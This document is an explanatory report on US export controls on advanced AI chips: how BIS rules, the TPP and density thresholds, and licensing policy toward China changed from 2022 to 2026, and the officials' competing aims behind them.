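# US export controls on advanced computing and AI chips: how the policy has changed and what firms must do to comply

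## What do the controls cover, and how is a chip's computing power counted?

The United States restricts sales abroad of its most powerful computing chips, which companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The restrictions date from October 2022, when China was the main target, and officials have widened, loosened and rewritten them several times since. A company that wants to send one of these chips to certain countries or customers, or for certain purposes, must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Since 19 November 2026, whether a company needs a licence has also depended on how much computing power the data centre receiving the chips rents out to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

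Officials justify the controls largely on military grounds. The first of these rules, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), links advanced chips and supercomputers to China's effort to modernise its armed forces with the help of civilian technology. The newest, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists what officials fear from the AI models that such chips can train and run, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

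The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump issued on 29 September, directed executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The legal meaning is the same, because the order's definition, quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal statute. Giella found agencies still using both terms. Agencies do not have to revise older regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The "advanced SI semiconductors" of the November 2026 rule are therefore the AI chips of the earlier rules, and applying the rule does not require deciding whether a chip could run a superhuman machine.

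### Who makes the rules

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, enacted that August as part of the annual defence bill. The act authorises controls on exports and on later movements of goods between and within foreign countries, and it allows for a list of controlled items and a licensing system. BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover thousands of products besides chips.

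Other departments help decide on licences. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* lists State, Defense and Energy among the voting members of the Operating Committee, an interagency body that Commerce chairs. Above it is the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of assistant-secretary rank from the same departments decide by majority vote. It is less clear who influences the rules themselves. In its press release on the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency to use about its own regulation. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the wording as a sign that the government had split over whether to issue the rule.

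Most of the major chip rules have been interim final rules, which BIS can put into force before taking comments. A US agency normally publishes a proposal and collects comments before issuing a binding regulation. The 2018 act exempts BIS from that sequence, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also invokes a general exemption for military and foreign affairs. BIS answered companies' comments on the October 2022 rule a year later, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also rewrote the definition of a controlled chip. The 132-page November 2026 rule went on public display on 16 November and took effect three days later, with comments open until 18 January 2027. Despite the name, companies must comply with an interim rule in full from the day it takes effect. One exception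 to the pattern is a January 2026 rule on chips for China, which was issued as an ordinary final rule.

### What a seller has to establish

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the use. Suppose a data centre in Germany orders servers containing Nvidia's H100 AI processor. The servers are on the control list, but Germany is not a destination for which BIS requires a licence. The sale may still need one if the data centre belongs to a company headquartered in Beijing or rents enough computing power to such companies, so the seller needs to check more than the shipping address.

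Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first character gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter A marks equipment. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, whether their makers call them graphics processors, tensor processors, custom accelerators or something else. ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Some products belong primarily to another entry, as a server with encryption functions may, so BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries in 2023 to cover them. This report calls chips and servers under any of these entries "covered chips."

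Most covered chips are made outside the United States, mainly in Taiwan. The EAR applies to them partly through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the goods need not contain any American parts. For example, a processor that a Taiwanese foundry makes on American equipment for a Chinese AI company can need a BIS licence even if it never enters the United States.

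The EAR distinguish three kinds of movement:

- An export is a shipment out of the United States, and goods in transit count as exports to their final destination. A server that leaves California for Vietnam by way of Singapore is an export to Vietnam.
- A reexport, under BIS's *Reexport*, is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. A Malaysian distributor who sells that server on to a buyer in Thailand is reexporting it.
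- An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. A data centre in Johor that sells its servers to the company next door has made one, even if the machines move fifty metres.

Because of the second and third, a foreign company with no American office can break US export law. Chips in a data centre on US soil have not been through any of the three, so National Law Review (2026) concludes that the November 2026 rule, as written, does not cover computing power rented from a facility inside the United States.

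BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The most important for the chip controls is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong is treated as part of China for these purposes, but Macau is outside the group, and the chip rules name it separately each time. BIS also requires licences for covered chips going to some countries that are under no embargo, mostly because of the risk that the chips will be sent on to other countries.

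Who receives a chip can matter more than where it is sent. Since 2023 the controls have applied to companies, wherever they are located, that have their headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) does. This report calls them "restricted companies". A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm is a restricted company, even if its staff and bank account are Singaporean. BIS added this test to stop firms from obtaining chips through foreign branches and subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The exact scope of the test is uncertain. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets a note in the November 2026 rule as requiring sellers to consider who controls a company as well as who owns it, which would bring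 in some firms with a minority Chinese shareholder who runs the business in practice.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties that cannot receive specified items without a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that in October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and that foundries anywhere in the world then needed a licence before delivering chips made for them with US technology. Because companies are listed by name, the restrictions can apply to a company that would pass every other test.

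Use is the hardest of these to check because it depends on what someone else does later. An early end-use control, in the October 2022 rule, required a licence for certain items if the buyer intended them for a supercomputer in China, even if the items would not otherwise have needed one. Such controls usually depend on the seller's "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS may infer knowledge from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a salesman who suspects that a buyer will forward servers to Shenzhen, and deliberately does not ask, may already have knowledge in the legal sense. A large part of chip compliance is now working out what evidence is enough to show that a seller had no such knowledge.

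If a licence is necessary, the seller applies to BIS, which decides under an announced licence review policy. A presumption of denial means the applicant should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review gives the application a real chance on its facts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but kept the licence requirement. News reports that the government has "allowed" a chip often confuse a change in review policy with the removal of the licence requirement, so a seller who relies on them and ships without a licence commits a violation.

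The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let a seller ship without a licence if it meets stated conditions. These exceptions are narrow for covered chips, and none applies to the new control on data centres that rent out computing power.

### Total processing performance

A chip falls under 3A090 because of its score. BIS calls the score total processing performance, or TPP, and defines it as follows:

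TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and an AI model's work consists mostly of these operations. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS may be the number already printed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

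The H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which a data sheet would show as about 989.5 trillion operations. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,832. The formula requires the rate for "dense" calculations. Nvidia also advertises a rate about twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, and using that rate would wrongly double the score.

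Multiplying by bit length keeps the score from depending on which number format the maker advertises. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so both formats give the same TPP of 15,832. However, TPP is a theoretical peak that real programs seldom reach, and it doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its larger and faster memory gives it a substantial advantage in running large models.

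A threshold on TPP alone would also be easy to evade, because a buyer barred from one large chip could connect several smaller ones that are each under the limit. In 2023 BIS addressed this by adding a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic silicon. An H100 has about 814 square millimetres, for a density of a little over 19. A chip a quarter of the size would have a TPP of only 3,958, but its density would still be over 19 because TPP and area shrink together. A chip a tenth of the size would fall just below 1,600, the lowest TPP at which 3A090 applies, but the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips. The same revision dropped an earlier test based on how fast a chip exchanges data with others.

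The current thresholds combine both measures. They appear in the February 2025 text of the regulation, and the November 2026 rule did not change them (Greenberg Traurig, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). A chip that meets any one row falls under the entry named in that row.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
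| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

Mondaq (2023) describes paragraph .a as covering the strongest data-centre chips and paragraph .b as covering weaker ones that are still useful for training large AI systems. Density alone can determine which paragraph applies, if either. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls under .a if it uses 300 square millimetres of silicon, for a density of about 6.7. It falls under .b at 400 square millimetres, where the density is 5, and under neither at 800, where the density is 2.5. The controls therefore tighten as the same computing power is packed into less silicon, and a designer can avoid them by using more silicon than necessary.

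Both paragraphs exclude chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is under 4,800, which excludes most gaming hardware. The most powerful gaming cards reach 4,800 and so fall under 3A090.a, though a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing may cover them. Another paragraph, 3A090.c, sets separate criteria for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

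The chips that AI companies most want score far above the 4,800 threshold. The H100 scores more than three times the threshold. National Law Review puts AMD's MI325X at about 20,900, Nvidia's B200 at 36,000 and its B300 at 54,000.

For a group of chips, the regulation uses aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' individual TPPs. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, and a single Nvidia rack of 72 B200s has about 2.6 million. The November 2026 rule limits computing power for restricted companies to an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or 758 H100s.

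## How did the rules on chips for China change between 2022 and 2025?

Between October 2022 and December 2024, BIS tightened the rules on chips for China three times, partly in response to what companies had done under the previous rules. In 2025 the government blocked one product, Nvidia's H20, and licensed it about four months later. It did both by dealing with Nvidia directly, without changing the published thresholds.

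### The October 2022 test

The first rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 for computing power, on a measure much like today's TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the company's main AI chip until the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second. It only just met both thresholds, which suggests that BIS chose them with that chip in mind. The H100 was well above both.

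The second condition had a technical rationale. Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between the chips are slow, the chips spend more time waiting. A fast chip with slow links is still useful for many jobs, but it should be worse for the largest training runs.

The chip controls on China took effect on 21 October 2022, with a presumption of denial for most licence applications, according to the Federal Register text of the rule. BIS expected the new requirements to lead to 1,600 more applications a year. The rule also added two foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chips and computers going to China and one for goods going into Chinese supercomputers. BIS also extended its control over foreign-made goods to cover 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing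 centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

Nvidia responded with two new products for China. The A800 was an A100 whose chip-to-chip link ran at 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was an H100 with its link cut from 900 to 400. Nvidia did not reduce their computing power for AI work. Because 3A090 covered only chips that met both of its conditions, the slower links put both products outside the rule, and Nvidia could legally sell them in China without the licence that the A100 and H100 needed.

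A year later BIS concluded that the slower links had not made enough difference. In its October 2023 Federal Register notice, BIS explained that some chips outside the 2022 test could train AI models nearly as well as the chips inside it. The notice gives no measurements, so it is hard to tell how much the slower links had reduced performance.

The 2022 rule also had geographical gaps. It did not mention Macau, so BIS extended the controls there in January 2023 because buyers might send goods on to mainland China (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). A larger gap was that the controls depended mainly on a chip's destination. According to the October 2023 notice, credible public reporting had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and ran data centres outside China.

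### October 2023: a different test and a wider map

BIS released the revised chip rule on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. It removed data-exchange speed from the test and added performance density, with the thresholds that still apply. Officials said the new test would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Removing the speed condition was enough to capture both chips, because they score above 4,800. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes the density measure as a way to pre-empt future workarounds.

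The new rule also dealt with purchases through other countries. BIS extended the licence requirement, with a presumption of denial, from China and Macau to all the D:5 countries. It also required licences for a further group of countries, but with a presumption of approval, mainly to track where the chips were going. Most importantly for Chinese buyers, it required a licence for sales of covered chips to restricted companies anywhere in the world. Before this, a Chinese cloud company could have used a German subsidiary to equip a data centre in Frankfurt with H100s without breaking any destination-based rule.

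The worldwide control applied to the delivery of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power from someone else's data centre. BIS knew this and asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible rules.

Under the rule's Notified Advanced Computing exception, sellers could ship some weaker chips, those in paragraph 3A090.b, to China without a licence. The seller notifies BIS before the first shipment, and the agencies have 25 calendar days to decide whether the seller may use the exception. The seller still has to check who the buyer is, because the exception does not cover military users.

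One commenter complained that the 2022 rule gave companies too little time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would also have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers and buy chipmaking equipment. It gave companies 30 days to prepare for most of the 2023 changes. A year later, news of a planned control leaked, which again gave buyers time to stockpile.

The first commercial effect was large. By early 2024, China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*). But Nvidia was already preparing another chip for China, the H20, which shows how closely a company can design a chip to fit a published threshold.

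The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. This is below 2,400, the lowest TPP threshold that applies to a data-centre chip of moderate density. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more can also fall under 3A090.b if its density is at least 3.2. The H20 uses the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, which gives it a density of about 2.9, so it falls just outside both rows of the test.

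To pass the 2023 test, Nvidia gave up about 85 percent of the H100's computing power. The test no longer covered data-exchange speed, so the H20 kept the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second. It also had more memory than the H100, and faster memory, at about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. Memory speed matters most when a company runs a finished model, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each piece of text it produces. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 test by selling China chips that were strong in computing and weak in communication, but the 2023 test led it to cut computing power and keep communication fast. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the H20 brought in about $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024.

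### December 2024: memory and chipmaking equipment

The next major rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), was mostly about the chips that China makes for itself. Chinese companies that designed their own AI processors could still buy abroad the high-bandwidth memory that those processors need. The rule controlled certain kinds of this memory. It took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers had until 31 December to comply with the memory provisions.

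BIS combined this with new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. One covers foreign-made machines with essential components, such as chips, that could not exist without US technology. A machine built in Singapore by a company with no American owners could come under the EAR because of a chip inside it. A companion rule added Chinese companies to the Entity List, some because they made or might make advanced chips and others because they made chipmaking equipment. BIS gave some of them a new designation, footnote 5, which brings more foreign-made goods under US control when the company is a party to the sale. The December rule also specified that a software key has the same classification as the software or hardware it unlocks. This matters for chip-design programs because their users need new keys to renew their software licences.

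Huawei, which makes the best-known Chinese AI chips, seems to have been ready for the memory control. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* says the plans leaked nearly six months in advance and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of memory. The quantity is less certain than the leak, because the institute was arguing for tighter controls and a private company's stocks are hard to estimate from outside. If the figure is about right, the control would have had little effect on Huawei's production until late 2025.

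The institute also says weak oversight of foundries let Huawei build up a sizeable stock of chip components made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. BIS addressed that gap in January 2025 with a rule on what foundries must check. That month it also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced.

None of this stopped sales of the H20. A Chinese company that could no longer import standalone high-bandwidth memory could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it attached.

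### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely (Nvidia 2025, a regulatory filing). The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, and it applied to all D:5 countries and to restricted companies elsewhere. A Commerce Department statement in Evertiq (2025) also named AMD's MI308.

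Interconnect speed was thus a criterion again, 18 months after BIS removed it from the regulation, but BIS did not add it back to the regulation. In April 2025, the H20 was still below the published thresholds.

The government's stated reason was the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This closely matches the wording of a power BIS gave itself in October 2022 to notify individual companies that a sale needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of such use. Under BIS's definition, a supercomputer must reach 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 does about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so roughly 4,500 of them within that space would qualify. Chinese AI companies were already working at that scale. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion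 charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that the machine on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model probably already breached the supercomputer restrictions.

The 2022 rule already required a licence for certain chips if the seller knew they were going into such a machine. From April 2025, Nvidia needed a licence even if it knew nothing about the buyer's plans.

Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock it could not sell and supplies it had committed to buy. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to its quarterly results of 28 May (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter. The $2.5 billion and $8 billion are missed sales, while the charge is a cost, so adding all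 three would overstate the loss. The company could absorb this, as its revenue in the following quarter rose 56 percent from a year earlier to $46.7 billion, with no H20 sales to China (Fortune, 2025).

By then the government had decided to allow some sales. Nvidia's own filing, quoted by Capital Brief, dates the first new licences to August. Fortune dates them to July, but the filing is better evidence. The licences let Nvidia ship certain H20 products to certain customers in China. The licence requirement remained, so customers without a licensed seller still could not buy them, as in April. President Trump also approved sales of AMD's MI308, according to the Congressional Research Service.

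The approval came with talk of an unusual financial condition. Nvidia's filing states that US officials had "expressed an expectation" that the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but the government had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia also warned investors that a request for the money could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that had no such arrangement. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* quotes the company's position that it did not have to pay until it saw a real regulatory document. The 15 percent was therefore not a tax or licence fee in force in 2025.

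It is also unclear whether the government could lawfully have collected the payment. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing a licence application. But Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so an H20 that goes straight from there to China is arguably not exported from a US state, and a payment that a company agrees to may be neither a tax nor a processing fee. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine the government's authority to receive the money. It also reported that some former officials had objected that Washington had previously refused to bargain with Beijing over export controls.

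There was little revenue to share because few Chinese customers bought H20s. Chinese authorities alleged that some of the chips contained backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to access or control them. Even without a formal ban, such an allegation from the government gives Chinese companies a strong reason to buy elsewhere. Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its next forecast, citing "geopolitical issues" (Fortune, 2025).

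TrendForce, citing CNBC, reported in November that the H20 had brought in about $50 million in the latest quarter, roughly 1 percent of what it had earned in the quarter when the April requirement arrived. The US government's 15 percent share would have been $7.5 million. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders never materialised, and blamed geopolitical tension and growing competition in China. She did not say how much each contributed, which would be hard to determine because official pressure against Nvidia also helps its Chinese competitors.

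### The rules in early December 2025

The table lists the main changes in order. The last column gives the policy for sales to China, which was often stricter than for other destinations under the same rule.

| Date | Measure | What it reached | Review policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip controls, based on computing power and data-exchange speed together | A100, H100 and similar chips; foreign-made goods for 28 listed organisations | Presumption of denial for most applications |
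| January 2023 | Extension to Macau | The same chips going to Macau | Unchanged |
| October 2023 | Data-exchange test removed, density test added; worldwide control on restricted companies | A800, H800 and some weaker data-centre chips | Presumption of denial; possible exception for weaker chips after 25-day notification |
| December 2024 | Memory control, new foreign direct product rules, Entity List additions | Memory for Chinese-designed processors; more foreign-made chipmaking equipment | Unchanged for processors |
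| April 2025 | Licence requirement for chips below the published thresholds | H20, MI308 and chips with similar bandwidth | Licence required; prospects of approval unclear |
| August 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Certain products for certain Chinese customers | Individual approvals |

At the start of December 2025, the October 2023 thresholds still determined which processors were covered chips. Nvidia could not ship its current generation, Blackwell, to China. The H20 was below the thresholds but still needed a licence, and Nvidia had barely used the licences it held. The government had not issued a regulation on the 15 percent revenue share. The H200, which had nearly seven times the H20's TPP, remained under the presumption of denial, but Washington changed its position on that chip next.

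## What have officials said the controls are for?

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to customers in China, with a share of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS had originally restricted such chips on military grounds, which the administration did not withdraw. But by then officials had given several other reasons for keeping or relaxing the controls, and these can lead to opposite decisions about the same chip. Some officials wanted the largest possible lead over China in computing. Others wanted the whole world, including China, to rely on American technology, or treated the controls as a source of revenue and of concessions in trade talks.

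### Denying China military capability

BIS explained its original reasons for the controls in the preamble to the October 2022 rule, published in the Federal Register. It wrote that China was using AI and supercomputers to make military planning and decisions faster and more accurate, to improve autonomous military systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and to do calculations for designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also objected on human rights grounds to China's use of AI tools to monitor and track its citizens. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, said in the announcement that his "north star" was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

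Although this aim is military, the restriction also covers Chinese online retailers and universities. The reason is China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the government removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. BIS argued that this policy makes it harder to tell which items are meant for military use, and so weakens any rule that depends on what a person knows about that use. BIS was writing about Americans who help Chinese factories make chips, but the same reasoning applies to selling chips.

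In 2022 BIS said it wanted to limit China's AI development "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security". The November 2026 rule is worded more broadly. In it, BIS says it wants to undermine restricted companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", because such models can support military and intelligence work. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show their users, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. BIS is now trying to deny a general capability that could have military uses, whoever is developing it.

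Neither preamble sets a test of success. The most direct test would be whether the Chinese military has less computing power than it would have had without the controls, but outsiders can't observe that. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, would start by counting chips. He writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) that the main purpose of the congressional hearings was to find out how many Nvidia chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies. Such a count would measure how well the government enforces the controls, but not how much the chips kept out of China would have helped its military.

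### The largest possible lead

In a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the first chip rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described a more ambitious aim. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

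Under a sliding scale, the government allows exports of older products as newer ones appear, so foreign buyers keep improving but stay a few years behind. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the limit should stay fixed while American products improve. The main chip threshold has stayed fixed at 4,800 since 2022, when Nvidia's strongest chip, the H100, scored about 3.3 times the threshold. The B300 scores more than 11 times the threshold. A Chinese company that can buy only chips below the threshold is therefore further behind than it was in 2022, unless Chinese manufacturers make up the difference.

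Allowing H200 sales is closer to the sliding scale, because buyers get a powerful chip but not the latest one. The H200 is older than the B300 and has about 29 percent of its computing power.

Sullivan also said the technology restrictions on Russia that year had shown that controls could go beyond prevention to "impose costs on adversaries" and eventually degrade their forces.

The Biden administration said it would confine this approach to a few technologies. WebJosh's *U.S. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan defends Biden's industrial policy* traces the phrase "small yard, high fence" to a 2023 speech by Sullivan at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The yard is the set of controlled technologies, and the fence is the strictness of the controls. The phrase does not indicate how far behind China should be in the controlled technologies.

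Controls on computing are also hard to keep narrow. In his 2022 speech, Sullivan called computing one of the "force multipliers" for the rest of technology and said it was leading to discoveries in nearly every scientific field. Restricting it therefore affects medicine and commercial software as well as weapons. The Chinese government regards the controls as an attempt to contain the country's rise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). US officials have denied wanting this, but the United States would find it difficult to gain the largest possible lead in such a widely useful technology without slowing China's economic development somewhat.

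Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, was more sceptical about how much controls could do. She told the Wall Street Journal in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", and put more weight on American investment and innovation. But when she announced the AI Diffusion Rule a month later, she said it would help keep the most advanced AI technology away from foreign adversaries, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The two statements are compatible if controls only buy time, which is a more modest aim than Sullivan's.

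### World adoption of American technology

Raimondo said the AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to build "a trusted technological ecosystem around the world". The Biden administration wanted other countries to use American AI chips, but under conditions that would keep them from adversaries. Nvidia objected that the rule's bureaucracy would squander America's technological advantage. The Trump administration largely agreed and announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

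The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exporting the full American "stack" of chips, models, software and standards to countries willing to join an American-led alliance, because they might otherwise turn to America's rivals. It also recommended denying advanced computing power to adversaries and enforcing the controls more strictly. The government can pursue both aims as long as it does not seek to sell to the countries it wants to restrict.

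These aims conflicted when officials applied the adoption aim to China. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack." He said China would not get America's best, second-best or third-best chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, judged who was winning by market share and warned that a ban would help Huawei. According to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips would discourage it from developing its own and keep it dependent.

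BIS had also worried about Chinese-made chips in 2022, writing in the preamble to its first rule that China's ability to produce advanced chips itself would be contrary to US interests. Lutnick and the officials who wrote that rule wanted to avoid the same outcome, but they disagreed about whether selling chips to China would prevent it. That part of the dispute depends on evidence about Chinese industry as much as on the officials' priorities.

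Announcing that a sale is meant to create dependence can also encourage the buyer to look for other suppliers. In his Brookings speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) warned that America's dependence on foreign suppliers gave other countries leverage over it, and called for more diverse supply chains. Chinese officials who heard Lutnick's remarks had the same reason to diversify.

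### Revenue and trade concessions

Trump stated the revenue aim when he announced the H200 decision. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes his social media post: "$25% will be paid to the United States of America." Success is easy to measure by whether the government receives the money. The Export Control Reform Act's statement of policy concentrates on national security and foreign policy, and does not include raising money among its purposes.

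Trade bargaining fits more easily under foreign policy, and senior officials have openly described the controls as a bargaining tool. In July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks with China in Geneva and London. Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets. Rare earths are metals used in motors, electronics and weapons, and China processes most of the world's supply.

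In autumn 2025 the United States and China negotiated directly over their export controls. On 29 September BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, which would have added thousands of subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced broad new export controls on rare earths. Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its new controls. The ownership rule would have affected many of the companies that buy AI chips, though neither country's measure was specifically about those chips.

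The trade talks seem to have prevented some measures. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that officials had told BIS to avoid tough export measures against China while the talks continued. The administration also decided not to add dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List, and lawmakers are examining that decision, according to International Business Times UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick*. The evidence linking that decision to the truce comes from press reports, because the government has published no policy of withholding additions.

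If the reports are right, the United States may have been trying more to avoid a loss than to win a concession. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers in June 2026 that a cut-off of critical minerals had been a theoretical threat two or three years earlier, and "then it actually happened" (IANS's *China competition now drives nearly every US diplomatic conversation, says Rubio*). On this view, a year in which BIS adds few Chinese companies to its list and the minerals keep arriving could count as a success, though an official whose aim is denial would see it as a failure.

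The Los Angeles Times reported that by November 2026 US officials were saying export controls were not up for negotiation with China. But it also reported that BIS's November 2026 rule had been delayed for months, partly because of Trump's efforts to improve relations with Xi.

### How the aims conflict

The H200 shows how much the aims differ. Officials have seldom said what would count as success, so the table's second column is mostly inferred from their statements. The third column shows what an official who cared about only one aim would decide.

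| Aim | Possible evidence of success | Should the US sell H200s to China? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny military capability | The Chinese military and its suppliers get little computing power from American chips | No |
| Keep the largest lead | The gap between American and Chinese computing power grows | No, at least until China can make an equivalent |
| Spread American technology | Chinese developers keep building on American chips | Yes, while the H200 is better than Chinese chips |
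| Raise revenue | The government receives its share | Yes, as many as customers will buy |
| Gain trade concessions | China keeps exporting rare earths or makes other concessions | Sometimes, depending on the talks |

Officials who want to deny chips to a rival will prefer low thresholds and a presumption that licenses will be refused, while those who want other countries to adopt US chips will prefer higher thresholds and a predictable supply. Officials who want to use the controls in bargaining need rules that the executive branch can relax or restore quickly, so they have reason to oppose limits that only Congress can change.

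Sacks made this last objection in January 2026, when, Roll Call reports, he shared a post complaining that a bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China, and added the word "Correct." The bill's sponsor, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Sacks that he would advise the president not to sell H200s. McGuire favours legislation on chip sales because it would stop a president from loosening the controls, which is the same reason Sacks opposes it.

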